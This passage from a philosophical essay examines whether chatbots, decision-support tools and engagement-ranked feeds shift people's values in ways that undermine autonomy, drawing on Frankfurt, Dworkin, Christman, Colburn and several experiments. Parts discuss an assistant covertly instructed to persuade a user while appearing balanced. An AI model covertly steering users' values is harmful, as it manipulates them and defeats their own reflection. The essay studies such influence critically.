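Dworkin can excuse a slant that someone notices and allows for, but the autocomplete experiment suggests that people can know about a slant without allowing for it. Participants who had read a warning still moved about as far as those who hadn't. So even if the recruiter's assistant disclosed its bias at the start, the woman might be no better at correcting for it, and the recruiter couldn't cite the disclosure as proof that her ranking was her own.

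People who know that someone wants to persuade them may discount good arguments along with bad ones, so the part of a shift that a warning removes is not necessarily the part due to manipulation. The 6.3-point shift that remained in the British experiment could be smaller or larger than the arguments justified. To find out what undistorted reflection would have produced, researchers would need to compare the participants with people who had discussed both sides fairly.

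For Christman, the danger is that the influence continues during the reflection meant to test it. If the assistant has made arguments for the job come to mind more easily, they may still do so when the woman reads the record and asks herself whether she minds. Christman requires independent evidence of such a distortion. The stronger effect of interactive suggestions is only weak evidence, since it doesn't show that people reflect worse later.

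If the problem is that one side's arguments are fresh in her mind, time and a fair statement of the other side should reduce it. Suppose the woman learns about the recruiter's instruction, hears the case for staying, and several weeks later still doesn't want to be rid of her new ranking. On Christman's theory, the ranking is then probably her own, even though the recruiter set out to produce it.

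## A thinking partner told to stay neutral

The recruiter's assistant had a purpose hidden from the woman. The chatbot in her original story had no hidden purpose and left the choice to her, which is probably more common. Teng and colleagues didn't test discussions of this kind, but Rahman and colleagues did, using assistants instructed not to take sides.

### Three dilemmas and one conversation

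The researchers recruited 200 adults in the United States for a single session of three rounds, lasting about half an hour. In each round, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in part of a questionnaire about values. In each dilemma, someone's own plans conflicted with what other people wanted or needed from them. One was the job offer. Another was about an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law. The third was about a 23-year-old who had signed a lease for a place two hours away, although his family relied on him for half the rent and most of a younger sibling's care.

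The experiment introduced AI only in the second round. In that round, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 to each, for up to ten minutes. The prompt described the model as "a thinking partner helping the reader reason through what to recommend". It named no values and instructed the model not to advocate any, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. These participants began by asking what was worth weighing and then typed freely. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated considerations already in the dilemma. The experiment therefore compares talking to an AI with reading AI-written text, and it had no group without AI in that round.

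The questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Respondents read short portraits of people and rate from one to six how much each person is like them. Rahman and colleagues divided the 57 portraits into three sets of 19, so that nobody rated the same portrait twice. They grouped the answers under four headings. Openness to change and self-enhancement (achievement and power) make up personal focus, while conservation (security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others) make up social focus.

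Someone who rates everything five has the same priorities as someone who rates everything three, so the researchers first subtracted each person's average rating. They then calculated:

personal-focus score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The multipliers are the numbers of portraits under each heading. A score of zero means that a person gives both sides equal weight.

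### A shift that faded by the next task

Before the second round, all four groups leaned towards social focus, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, all three chatbot groups leaned towards personal focus. Relative to the change in the control group, scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These increases equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations, about as large as the effects in experiments designed to change particular values.

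Self-enhancement accounted for the shift. Participants gave more weight to getting ahead, but their raw ratings of self-transcendence changed little, so they reported about as much concern for others as before.

In the third round, with a new dilemma and no AI, the chatbot groups no longer differed significantly from the control group. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, less than they had risen, and a further rise of 0.11 in the control group closed most of the remaining gap. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small lasting effect. The influence clearly weakened, but the results don't show that it vanished.

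It isn't clear why three different chatbots moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues suspect a shared bias, because other studies have found that commercial models express values typical of rich Western countries. That evidence comes from what models write in other settings, not from these conversations. Some of the shift may also come from extra thought and material, because the chatbot users spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the control group and, unlike the control group, could come across considerations that weren't in the dilemma. The study's design can't separate these effects from that of the exchange itself.

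Participants were also advising strangers. Someone deciding about her own life might be harder to influence because she knows what she wants, or easier because she talks for longer and reveals more. The experiment doesn't show which. It also measured what people reported about their values, not what they went on to do.

### What users thought and what they wrote

Participants rated their chatbot on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. All three chatbots averaged above the midpoint on every measure. Together, the ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people shifted, which could easily be due to chance. People who had only read the fixed text rated it almost as highly.

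Rahman and colleagues do not report asking participants whether they noticed a change in themselves. Probably few could have, because nobody had told them that the study was about changes in values, and each round used different portraits, so they couldn't compare their answers. The effect was also a difference between them and a control group they never met.

The conversations did influence the advice. Each person's advice was closer in wording and meaning to the messages she had received than to messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. People weren't copying the messages, since the longest shared sequence averaged about one and a half words, not counting common words like "the". Advice from different people did not become more alike, but ChatGPT users covered a narrower range of ideas than before, relative to the control group. The other two groups showed a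 weaker tendency in the same direction.

But how much people borrowed from their chatbot did not explain how far their values shifted. So even if the woman's reasons for taking the job echoed the chatbot's wording, this would not show that the chatbot had changed her priorities.

### Is a passing change of weights a change of values?

Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's general hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active while she makes a particular judgement. They don't conclude that people's underlying values changed, and they compare the effect to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass.

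The comparison suggests that people have settled priorities to return to, which is doubtful when a decision is close. People always report their priorities in some setting, and participants in this experiment gave even their first scores just after advising a stranger. The woman might put family first after visiting her parents and career first after a good performance review, and it isn't obvious that either ranking shows what she really values. It would make sense to call the later weights a deflection if her long-standing values clearly favoured staying. But if those values left the decision close, something about the day she decided was going to tip it anyway.

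A shift like this seems to leave her general hierarchy alone but change how much two of her values count in one decision. It is still a value shift while it lasts, and it can matter a great deal. Research that Rahman and colleagues cite finds that the values active during a judgement best predict the choice. If the woman signs the contract half an hour after the conversation, the job will last much longer than the shift that led her to take it, but if she waits until the weekend, the conversation may not affect her choice.

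### From an average to one person

These results are group averages, so they don't show whether the conversation influenced the woman. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and that the chatbot group's average is *d* standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen chatbot user will then have a higher personal-focus score than a randomly chosen control participant with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is 60% for *d* = 0.37 and 64% for *d* = 0.51, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

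The same average can also hide very different individual histories. ChatGPT's 0.43 points could mean that:

- everyone moved by 0.43 points;
- half the users moved by 0.86 points and the rest didn't move; or
- 70% moved one point towards personal focus and 30% moved 0.9 points the other way.

To see how much this leaves open about a decision, suppose for simplicity that people accept a job like the woman's exactly when their personal-focus score is above the control group's median. Half of the control participants would then accept it, and with *d* = 0.51 about 70% of the chatbot users would. If the conversation turned nobody against the job, it made the difference for 20 out of every 70 users who accepted, or 29%. If it also turned some people against the job, it must have turned more people towards it to produce the same total. At the extreme, it made the difference for 50 out of 70, or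 71%. So if we know only that the woman used the chatbot and took the job, the probability that she would otherwise have refused could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. Recruiting more participants would make the 70% estimate more precise but would barely narrow that range.

Comparing her scores before and after the conversation wouldn't settle it either. In a preliminary study with 100 people, Rahman and colleagues checked how well one set of 19 portraits agreed with another. Reliability for the four headings ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. If the personal-focus score is about that reliable, measurement error alone would often change one person's result by half a point, more than the average effect.

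Even a perfect measurement would show only that she had changed, not what caused the change. The same problem arises in an earlier experiment by Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, in which one chatbot was told to discuss US defence spending neutrally. About two-thirds of its users kept their original view, and the rest moved in both directions, some towards more spending and some towards less. The average change among all its users was not statistically significant. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, we can't tell which of these people would have changed their minds without one.

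The effect fades quickly, which suggests a better experiment. Someone could toss a coin before each of many small decisions to decide whether to consult the chatbot, then compare the results. This would show how susceptible she is, which is more relevant to her than an average over strangers, but it wouldn't show what happened on the day she signed.

### Deciding on borrowed weights

We can apply Frankfurt's test without any of this history, because it depends only on whether the woman was satisfied with her ranking when she signed. The questionnaire didn't cover that, but someone could ask her.

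Her satisfaction may have been short-lived, which is a difficulty for Frankfurt. If she would have changed her ranking back after lunch, she was wrong to expect that more reflection would make no difference. But Frankfurt requires only that she expected this, not that she was right, so the ranking still counts as her own. One could object that "wholehearted" doesn't normally describe a commitment this fragile. Frankfurt could agree about someone whose priorities swing back and forth all day, since that person never makes up their mind. But someone whose priorities shift once, without her noticing, isn't wavering. Frankfurt's test is even easier to pass when the influence goes unnoticed, because people have no inclination to undo a change they don't know about.

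Even though nobody intended the shift, Dworkin needs to know whether the conversation made her reflection worse and whether that changed the result. The averages can't show whether it changed the result for one person, and they don't clearly show whether the group's reflection got worse. All three chatbots moved people the same way, whereas the two social media assistants pushed in opposite directions. The chatbots' shared direction could reflect a shared bias or a shared correction. People advising strangers may first tell them to put others first, then realise after some discussion that the strangers' own plans matter too. The advice also contained a narrower range of ideas, which could mean that people overlooked relevant considerations or that they better understood what was important.

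The fading counts slightly against the idea that the conversation corrected a mistake. If people had realised that they usually give ambition too little weight, we might expect them to remember it one task later. But they may have learned something that applied only to the dilemma they discussed. The control group doesn't help much to settle this, because its members had no conversation, rather than the same conversation without a slant.

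Christman's test also seems to need the missing history, but it can sometimes give a verdict without it. The woman has to react to an adequate description of how her ranking arose. Nobody can tell her whether the conversation tipped the balance, but someone could describe both possibilities and ask her about each. She might say that if the chatbot tipped the balance, she is glad it did, and that if it didn't, she has nothing to object to. Since one of the descriptions is true and neither alienates her from her ranking, she isn't alienated from it. If she wants to be rid of the ranking in both cases, it isn't her own. The missing history prevents a verdict only if her answer depends on which description is true. People may be poor at predicting how they would react to a possibility, but she can at least answer the question.

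The timing of her answer also matters. Straight after the conversation, she would be judging her new weights by those same weights. A few days later she would probably be judging by her usual ones, which is fairer, but by then she may no longer hold the new ones. She would have to consider whether she can accept having decided by them. Christman's theory doesn't quite cover this case, because his 2009 conditions concern basic values, and priorities that last an afternoon don't organise a person's life. But moving to another city does, so it seems reasonable to extend his test to the weights behind a decision that large. If she repeatedly rejects those weights when she looks back, she didn't decide by values of her own, even if she was content when she signed.

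### Influence that has to stay hidden

All three theories have some trouble with influence that nobody notices, but Ben Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) goes further and treats hiddenness itself as what makes a value alien. Colburn discusses people who unconsciously adjust their preferences to the options they have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He argues that such preferences result from covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. This undermines her autonomy because she hasn't decided on those preferences for herself. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can get may end up with the same preferences, but she can know why she has them.

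The word "necessarily" is important. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, imagines waking up with a desire to climb Ben Nevis and being unable to work out why. Perhaps he saw a photograph of the mountain a few days before. He didn't notice the influence, but nothing need be wrong with the desire. For an explanation to be covert, three things have to be true:

- the facts it cites, together with general laws, are enough to produce the preference;
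- the person doesn't believe all of those facts; and
- she couldn't believe them all while they still explained her preference.

Colburn's main example is a film with ice cream adverts that flash by too quickly for anyone to see. When a viewer finds out about them, she may stop wanting ice cream. She may still want it for reasons of her own, in which case Colburn thinks the adverts were probably not the real explanation. Or she may be stuck with a craving she would rather not have. In each case, the adverts explain an ordinary desire for ice cream only as long as she doesn't know about them.

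This offers Dworkin a principled way to tell which influences subvert reflection. It also gives a reason to care about the distinction. People's own accounts of why they want something normally carry special authority, and covert influence makes those accounts false.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with such preferences. He distinguishes the causes of a preference from the reasons that justify it, and the cause of acquiring a preference from the cause of keeping it. Someone who learns about the adverts and still wants ice cream because it tastes good has a reason to keep her preference, even though the adverts may have caused it. She can know the true origin of her preference and be happy with it. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn would add a condition about repudiation. If this means that a hidden origin matters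 only when the person would reject the preference on learning where it came from, Colburn's view is close to Christman's.

Under Colburn's distinction, the chatbot's influence on the woman could be either covert or merely unnoticed. If she could say that the four paragraphs about her career persuaded her and that she is glad they did, the influence was merely unnoticed, like that of the photograph of Ben Nevis. If it worked only because she thought the answer was balanced, and she would otherwise have discounted it, it was covert. The same paragraphs could therefore be a covert influence on one user and a merely unnoticed one on another. Colburn accepts something similar about subliminal adverts, which he thinks might leave a few unusual people's preferences authentic.

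Some influence by chatbots probably depends on concealment. In the British experiment on persuasion, telling people about the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. Nobody has run the equivalent test on the neutral thinking partners, and the fading of the effect would complicate it. If the woman learned about the slant and her old priorities returned, the news might have changed her mind, or the effect might have worn off. Researchers could separate the two by having another group wait equally long without being told. But that would again produce an average, and Colburn's definition depends on what explains one person's preference. The experiment alone can't show that the chatbot changed this woman's priorities, only that conversations like hers tend to change people's priorities.

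## Decision tools that change what professionals value

The woman with the job offer consulted a chatbot about one decision, but a doctor or a recruiter may use the same decision tool many times a day for years, so a small influence on each decision can accumulate. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that this can leave professionals with values that aren't authentically theirs. Their paper started a dispute over whether such a change in values matters if nobody manipulated anyone.

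### Values within one field of work

Much of the earlier work on AI-supported decisions is about the people they affect, such as job applicants. Buijsman and colleagues study the autonomy of the person who uses the tool, and only within the field where she uses it. They divide this autonomy into skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authentic value-formation, the capacity to form values and preferences about the field that are really her own. One such value is how much a recruiter cares about giving unusual applicants a chance. Someone could lose autonomy at work in either respect and keep it everywhere else.

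Buijsman and colleagues criticise "static" accounts of authenticity, on which a person's motives are authentic as long as they fit the values she has when she decides. They count Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts as static. This is right about Frankfurt's account and Dworkin's 1988 definition, but not about Dworkin's older formula, which is partly historical.

Their own approach is historical and draws partly on Christman. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic, and they propose only one basic condition, that the person must be able, at least in principle, to become aware of the change. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments that shape how she sees the world, deliberates and acts.

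### A hiring manager and her shortlist

In one of their examples, a hiring manager at a technology company has 250 applicants for a junior job, wants to interview five or six, and uses an AI system to filter the résumés. She is committed to treating every applicant fairly, but such filters often exaggerate human biases, so she may be acting against her own values without knowing it.

So far her values haven't changed. But suppose the filter marks people down for employment gaps, and she uses it for three years. She rarely meets anyone with a gap, and the people she does meet mostly turn out well. She comes to admire an unbroken career and to care less about giving people a second chance. By now she would draw up much the same shortlist by hand. Her decisions no longer conflict with her values. On a static account her position has therefore improved, which is a good reason to want a historical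 account.

Her values may not have changed, though. She may only have come to believe that people with gaps do worse work. If so, good evidence to the contrary should lead her to choose candidates as she did before. Her values have changed only if she would still give second chances less weight after correcting that belief.

Assuming she would, Frankfurt counts the new priority as hers as long as she is satisfied with it. For Dworkin, the priority isn't hers if she holds it because the filter impaired her reflection. The filter removed most of the applicants who might have changed her mind, which made her worse at weighing the case for second chances. For Christman, it depends on how she would react to learning all this. She might be dismayed and want her old priorities back, or she might think she used to be sentimental.

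### What the studies measured

The evidence that decision tools change professional values is mostly indirect. Buijsman and colleagues rely on a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images. Those with a biased AI assistant made more errors in the direction of its bias than those without one, and they still made more in a later round without it. People who said they trusted the assistant more also made more errors. Buijsman and colleagues note that the study included only one unaided task. A bigger limitation is that it measured errors rather than values. Someone who has picked up a tool's bias may care just as much as before about getting the diagnosis right.

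Buijsman and colleagues' other evidence also bears only indirectly on the workplace. The social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions on a public question. Kidd and Birhane predict that people absorb bias most easily when they are uncertain and curious, and Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommender systems. Rahman and colleagues did find a shift in value priorities, but it faded by the next task. Buijsman and colleagues say they "postulate" lasting shifts from repeated use, which seems the right word because none of these studies followed professionals for months to see whether their priorities changed.

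Such a study is possible, because decisions under uncertainty can reveal values. Suppose a doctor orders a further test whenever the expected harm of missing a disease exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of disease, *M* the harm of a missed case and *F* the harm of a false alarm, she orders the test when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

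If a professional thinks a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold for acting is a 5% probability. If she later waits until the probability reaches 10%, she is acting as if a missed case were only nine times as bad. Researchers who recorded only her decisions couldn't tell whether her priorities or her probability estimates had changed. To separate the two, they could ask for her estimate in each case and have her work without the decision tool, so that she wasn't following its advice.

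A doctor could learn a different threshold from a tool without anyone mentioning values. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* points out that developers have to decide what counts as an error and how to balance accuracy against efficiency. The resulting recommendations can steer clinicians as if these choices were clinical facts, which the paper calls "algorithmic value imposition". Values could plausibly enter a professional's decisions this way, but a doctor could follow a tool's threshold for years and still disagree with it.

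### Can a shift be inauthentic without a manipulator?

The argument of *Autonomy by Design* runs roughly as follows:

- Working with a decision tool can change a professional's values without her noticing, and such changes can last and accumulate.
- She can judge whether a change fits her practical identity only if she is able to become aware of it.
- A change that she is unable to judge in this way isn't authentic.
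- So decision tools can give professionals inauthentic values.

This argument doesn't require a manipulator, but it does require that people be unable to notice the changes. The experiments show at most that people didn't notice them. Colburn drew a similar distinction between covert influences and merely unnoticed ones. The hiring manager could compare her recent shortlists with her old ones, so she can in principle become aware of the change, which means it satisfies the awareness condition. The remedies that Buijsman and colleagues propose also assume that people can become aware of such changes. Their argument would be stronger if it relied on what the manager would think of her new priority once she knew about it, which is Christman's test.

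Aboodi criticised the paper in a commentary, *Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision–Support?* (2025). According to Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, their reply to him, he argues that such shifts may be a problem if they result from manipulation, but aren't an independent problem. One could defend this claim in three steps:

- Working life constantly changes what people care about, and they often don't notice.
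- Nobody thinks that these changes are a problem in themselves.
- If a change that comes from an AI tool is a problem, something else must make it one, and manipulation is the obvious candidate.

The first two steps seem right, but the third leaves out other possible explanations, including harm to other people. In a separate 2025 article on critical thinking, Aboodi himself defends a worry about relying on AI by appealing only to its possible bad outcomes, not to the value of autonomy or authenticity. One can object to the hiring manager's new priority on the same grounds, because it is unfair to applicants with employment gaps whether or not it is authentically hers. Such harm to others probably explains much of what is troubling about professional cases.

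Technology can change what professionals value without anyone manipulating them. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, uses the term "value drift" for a gradual change in what feels acceptable as people adapt their work to what technology makes easy. Its example is a manager who drafts performance feedback with AI to avoid a hard conversation. Suppose that this manager used to pride himself on his candour, and that after five years of smooth AI drafts he regards candour as bad manners. Then he finds his old notes, sees how the change came about, and badly wants to be someone who tells people the truth again. On Christman's theory, his newer attitude was probably not his own, even though nobody tried to change it. It would be strange to deny that he could be estranged from it just because nobody manipulated him.

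So if Christman is right, a value shift can be inauthentic without a manipulator. But this doesn't refute Aboodi, who could accept that the manager is estranged from his attitude and deny that this is a problem for designers of AI tools. People also become estranged from their earlier values when they are promoted or reach middle age. Buijsman and colleagues therefore need a further premise, and in their reply they add that designers have to take alienation from one's identity into account. That premise is most plausible when a developer could foresee the change and easily prevent it.

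The dispute also depends on what counts as manipulation. Some philosophers require an intention to manipulate, while others think carelessness is enough. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often impossible to identify when algorithms select what people see. If carelessness is enough, a company that never checked how its résumé filter affected recruiters may have manipulated them. Aboodi could then accept many of his opponents' conclusions, especially since *Autonomy by Design* says that inauthentic shifts can often be seen as a type of manipulation.

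Aboodi's view is closest to Dworkin's, because both look for outside interference and can treat most unnoticed changes as harmless. They differ over accidents, because Dworkin could object to the résumé filter even if nobody intended its bias. Dworkin would have weaker grounds for objecting to the manager's loss of candour, unless the drafts had made the manager worse at reflecting on it. Buijsman and colleagues need Christman's account for that case. Frankfurt supports neither side, since he thinks that even a manipulated value can be a person's own.

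Aboodi's earlier work on manipulation may put him closer to Christman than this suggests. In a 2023 chapter, he and Shlomo Cohen argue that manipulation disrespects a person's "deliberative project", her ongoing effort to run her life by her own ideals, policies and plans. On their view, whether making someone less rational is disrespectful depends on how much rationality matters to her project. If these projects are what matters, damage to them seems to count even when manipulation didn't cause it. Aboodi could correctly reply that damage isn't the same as disrespect, but there would still be reason to prevent the damage.

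There may be a political reason to put manipulation first. In a similar debate about personalised AI advisers, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) reports an objection from Queloz, who thinks liberal societies should prevent the worst evils before pursuing the greatest goods. Queloz fears that Lang's concern with identity over time neglects the risk that powerful people could use the advisers to manipulate others. But even if manipulation is the more urgent problem, it needn't be the only one.

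### Is authenticity a Western concern?

Buijsman and colleagues argue that people from cultures that are not WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) are especially at risk, because language models mostly reflect WEIRD values, which are more likely to clash with these people's identities. Aboodi replies that the concern with inauthenticity and autonomy is itself unique to WEIRD cultures. If he is right, anyone who appeals to authenticity to protect a non-Western doctor from Western values is also imposing a Western value on her.

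The evidence on cultural differences is contested, and it concerns the slightly different question of whether people believe in a "true self". In the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club*, a defender of research on this belief claimed that it appears across several cultures, but not that anyone had shown it to be universal. Another contributor noted that anthropologists have disputed whether the category of the self is universal since an essay by Marcel Mauss in 1938. People could believe in a true self without caring much about being true to it, or care whether they can stand by their commitments without believing in a true self.

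None of the three theories requires a hidden true self or an independent way of life. For Dworkin, a person who defers to a priest can still be autonomous, and someone who lets her family decide can pass Christman's test too. Aboodi's objection seems stronger against the ideal of expressing one's individuality than against these theories.

Suppose a doctor works where families normally hear about a grave diagnosis before the patient does. She uses a tool that drafts letters addressed directly to patients, and after some years she thinks that the patient's right to know comes first. She has come to value individual autonomy. If she learned how this happened, she might be grateful, or she might feel that she had let down the families she serves and want to put them first again. She could react in the second way without caring about anything she would call authenticity.

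One part of the objection still holds. Christman makes the individual the judge of her own values, but some people may see their working priorities as belonging to their family or profession, and so not as theirs to accept or reject. Such a person wouldn't repudiate a new priority, so it would count as hers by default, even if it appalled her community. Whether people outside WEIRD cultures face a greater risk is also an open empirical question. All the participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, for example, were in the United States.

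### Friction, reflection and adaptive tools

To protect authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", which means deliberately interrupting people's use of a tool so that they reflect. A résumé filter might ask the hiring manager what she is looking for before it shows her a shortlist. They accept that this needs more testing. In a trial reported in the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), some of the 3,793 British and American participants received AI advice that encouraged them to reflect. The trial found that AI can reduce bias, but the effect depends on the AI's design and the kind of bias. It tested four well-known biases, such as throwing good money after bad, but did not test effects on values.

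How much friction helps depends on the theory. For Frankfurt, asking the manager about her priorities might be enough, since it could lead her to decide which of them she wants to act on. Dworkin's test requires her to weigh the considerations better, and slowing down doesn't show her the applicants the filter removed. Adding a few of them to each shortlist at random would help more. Christman's theory requires her to know how and why her priorities have changed, which she won't learn from a message asking whether she is sure.

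They also recommend that professionals regularly work without AI to maintain their skills, and this practice could supply that history. If the manager ranked a set of résumés by hand before the company introduced the filter, and a similar set every six months afterwards, she could see how her priorities had changed. Colleagues who didn't use the filter could do the same, which would indicate how much of the change would likely have happened anyway. She could then say whether she wanted to keep her new priorities.

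*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two further forms of friction: "reflection machines" and defeaters, pieces of information that give a user reason to doubt a system's output. A warning that an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data would be a defeater. It would help the manager judge that recommendation, but it wouldn't help her see how three years of recommendations had affected her priorities.

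Because people can't examine every small shift, Buijsman and colleagues also want tools to adapt to their users' values. This could prevent some unwanted shifts, but a tool that adapted to the hiring manager now would reinforce the priority she got from the filter. It would also adapt to recruiters who were biased from the start. Buijsman and colleagues warn that designers must weigh the benefits of personalisation against concerns about privacy and algorithmic bias.

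Having people and AI systems work independently may protect values better than either friction or adaptation. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast-screening trial in which a radiologist and an AI system examined the same scans separately, and a concern from either led to further tests. They recommend independent roles mainly to preserve skills, but a radiologist who doesn't see the system's output also can't absorb its trade-offs. This works for screening, though not for tasks like drafting feedback, where people use the tool for its output.

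None of these measures helps much when people face penalties for disagreeing with a tool. The NarxCare system predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than it advises are suspected of overprescribing and risk losing their licences or even being prosecuted. A doctor in this position might come to care less about untreated pain because it is uncomfortable to care about something she can't treat without risk to herself, much as Colburn's fox stopped wanting the grapes. Reflection might show her what had happened, but acting on her old priorities would still put her licence at risk.

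## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

The hiring manager knew she was using a tool to make decisions, but someone scrolling through a social media feed usually isn't deciding anything and hasn't asked for advice. A ranking determines what she sees, mostly by predicting how she will react to each post. After several hundred evenings, the ranking may have affected what she cares about, but there is no single conversation or shortlist she could go back and examine.

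### How the ranking works

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes the process in four stages, following an account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The platform removes posts that break its rules, then narrows what may be millions of items to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. It gives each of these a score and finally adjusts the order, for example so that one account doesn't fill the top of the list. A simplified version of the score is:

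value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the estimated probability that the user will like the post, and dwell time is how long she will spend on it. A 5% chance that she shares a post adds as much to its score as a 50% chance that she likes it. The negative terms are a form of quality control. The platform estimates the engagement terms mainly from her past behaviour and how similar users reacted to similar posts.

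The code that X (2026) released for its "For You" feed uses a formula of the same basic form. A model adapted from the language model Grok predicts 15 possible reactions to a post, including replying, lingering and blocking its author, and the post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. One of the reactions, marking a post "not interested", comes closer than the others to stating what the user wants. But neither formula has a term for whether the user wants to be someone who enjoys such posts.

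### Desires that behaviour doesn't reveal

Brown thinks authenticity has several dimensions, and he discusses two. One is volitional alignment, an idea he takes from Frankfurt, which means acting on desires that one reflectively endorses. The other is self-understanding. He argues that current feeds harm volitional alignment but can help with self-understanding.

To explain the harm, he imagines a user who skips one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy videos like the second one. Or it may only have caught his eye, and he may have no preference between the two, want more like the first, or think both are a waste of time. He may have hated it and watched anyway, or his spouse may have been talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish between these possibilities. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) complain more broadly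 that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

Brown concludes that feeds "foster volitional misalignment by design", but this doesn't quite follow. A ranking that can't track people's second-order desires will satisfy some of them by luck and frustrate others. It would frustrate them systematically only if people's behaviour differed from those desires in some regular way. There is some evidence that it does. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, 78% of participants set limits on their screen time that they couldn't easily override, and still used them in the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people apparently spend more time on their phones than they would like, but this doesn't show that they dislike what the ranking selects.

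Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's selection of tweets in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

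Overall, people said they wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. So Brown's claim seems right about political tweets but not about the feed as a whole.

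Wanting to see more of something is a first-order desire, though, not a second-order one. A person can truthfully say she wants more tweets about a political quarrel and still wish quarrels interested her less. To test Brown's claim, researchers would also have to ask people whether they want to be drawn to such tweets.

Ranking tweets by what people say they want doesn't remove the partisanship either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by that person's stated preferences, which reduced anger and hostility. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. With so few tweets per person, the study may understate how much people want civil disagreement. The result wouldn't trouble Frankfurt, since he never required second-order volitions to be fair-minded.

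A two-month field experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower (Northwestern University, 2026). The third feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

Brown's complaint is mainly about what people do rather than which values are theirs. Someone who scrolls for an hour while wishing she were reading a novel resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and her wish to read is still her own. If after a year she no longer wishes she were reading, her desires no longer conflict and Brown's complaint no longer applies, but the feed may have changed her more than it had when she still wanted to read.

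### Learning about oneself from a feed

More hopefully, Brown argues that people can learn who they are from what a platform recommends. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist it called "sapphic". Brown compares this to learning about oneself from friends, who can also notice things introspection misses. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to algorithms about their own minds give up the task of making up their minds. Brown replies that House didn't defer, because she answered for herself the question the recommendations raised.

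The danger is that people misread the recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, who grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now sees herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed contains a lot of material for conservative Muslim women, so she concludes that she must behave like one and begins to avoid her relatives. But the platform may be showing her this material only because of where she lives. Brown therefore wants platforms to explain what they mean by phrases such as "users like you".

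House's story shows that a feed can prompt a true discovery, but not how often this happens. Brown cites studies finding that people make up their own theories of how feeds work, which are often wrong. A feed can also influence the behaviour it later reflects. House presumably didn't become attracted to women because of Netflix. But suppose a platform shows someone more career advice because she once lingered on a clip, and she watches it because it is there. A year later, her feed will partly reflect the platform's earlier choices. If she takes it as evidence that she was always ambitious, she will be wrong about the past, even if she has since become ambitious.

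Brown also sees a conflict between the two dimensions. If House had received only what she asked for, she might never have seen the playlist. He suggests that platforms could tell users which groups their behaviour resembles and ask whether they want more of what those groups like. This would help Farah understand today's recommendations, but not how she had come to resemble the group.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

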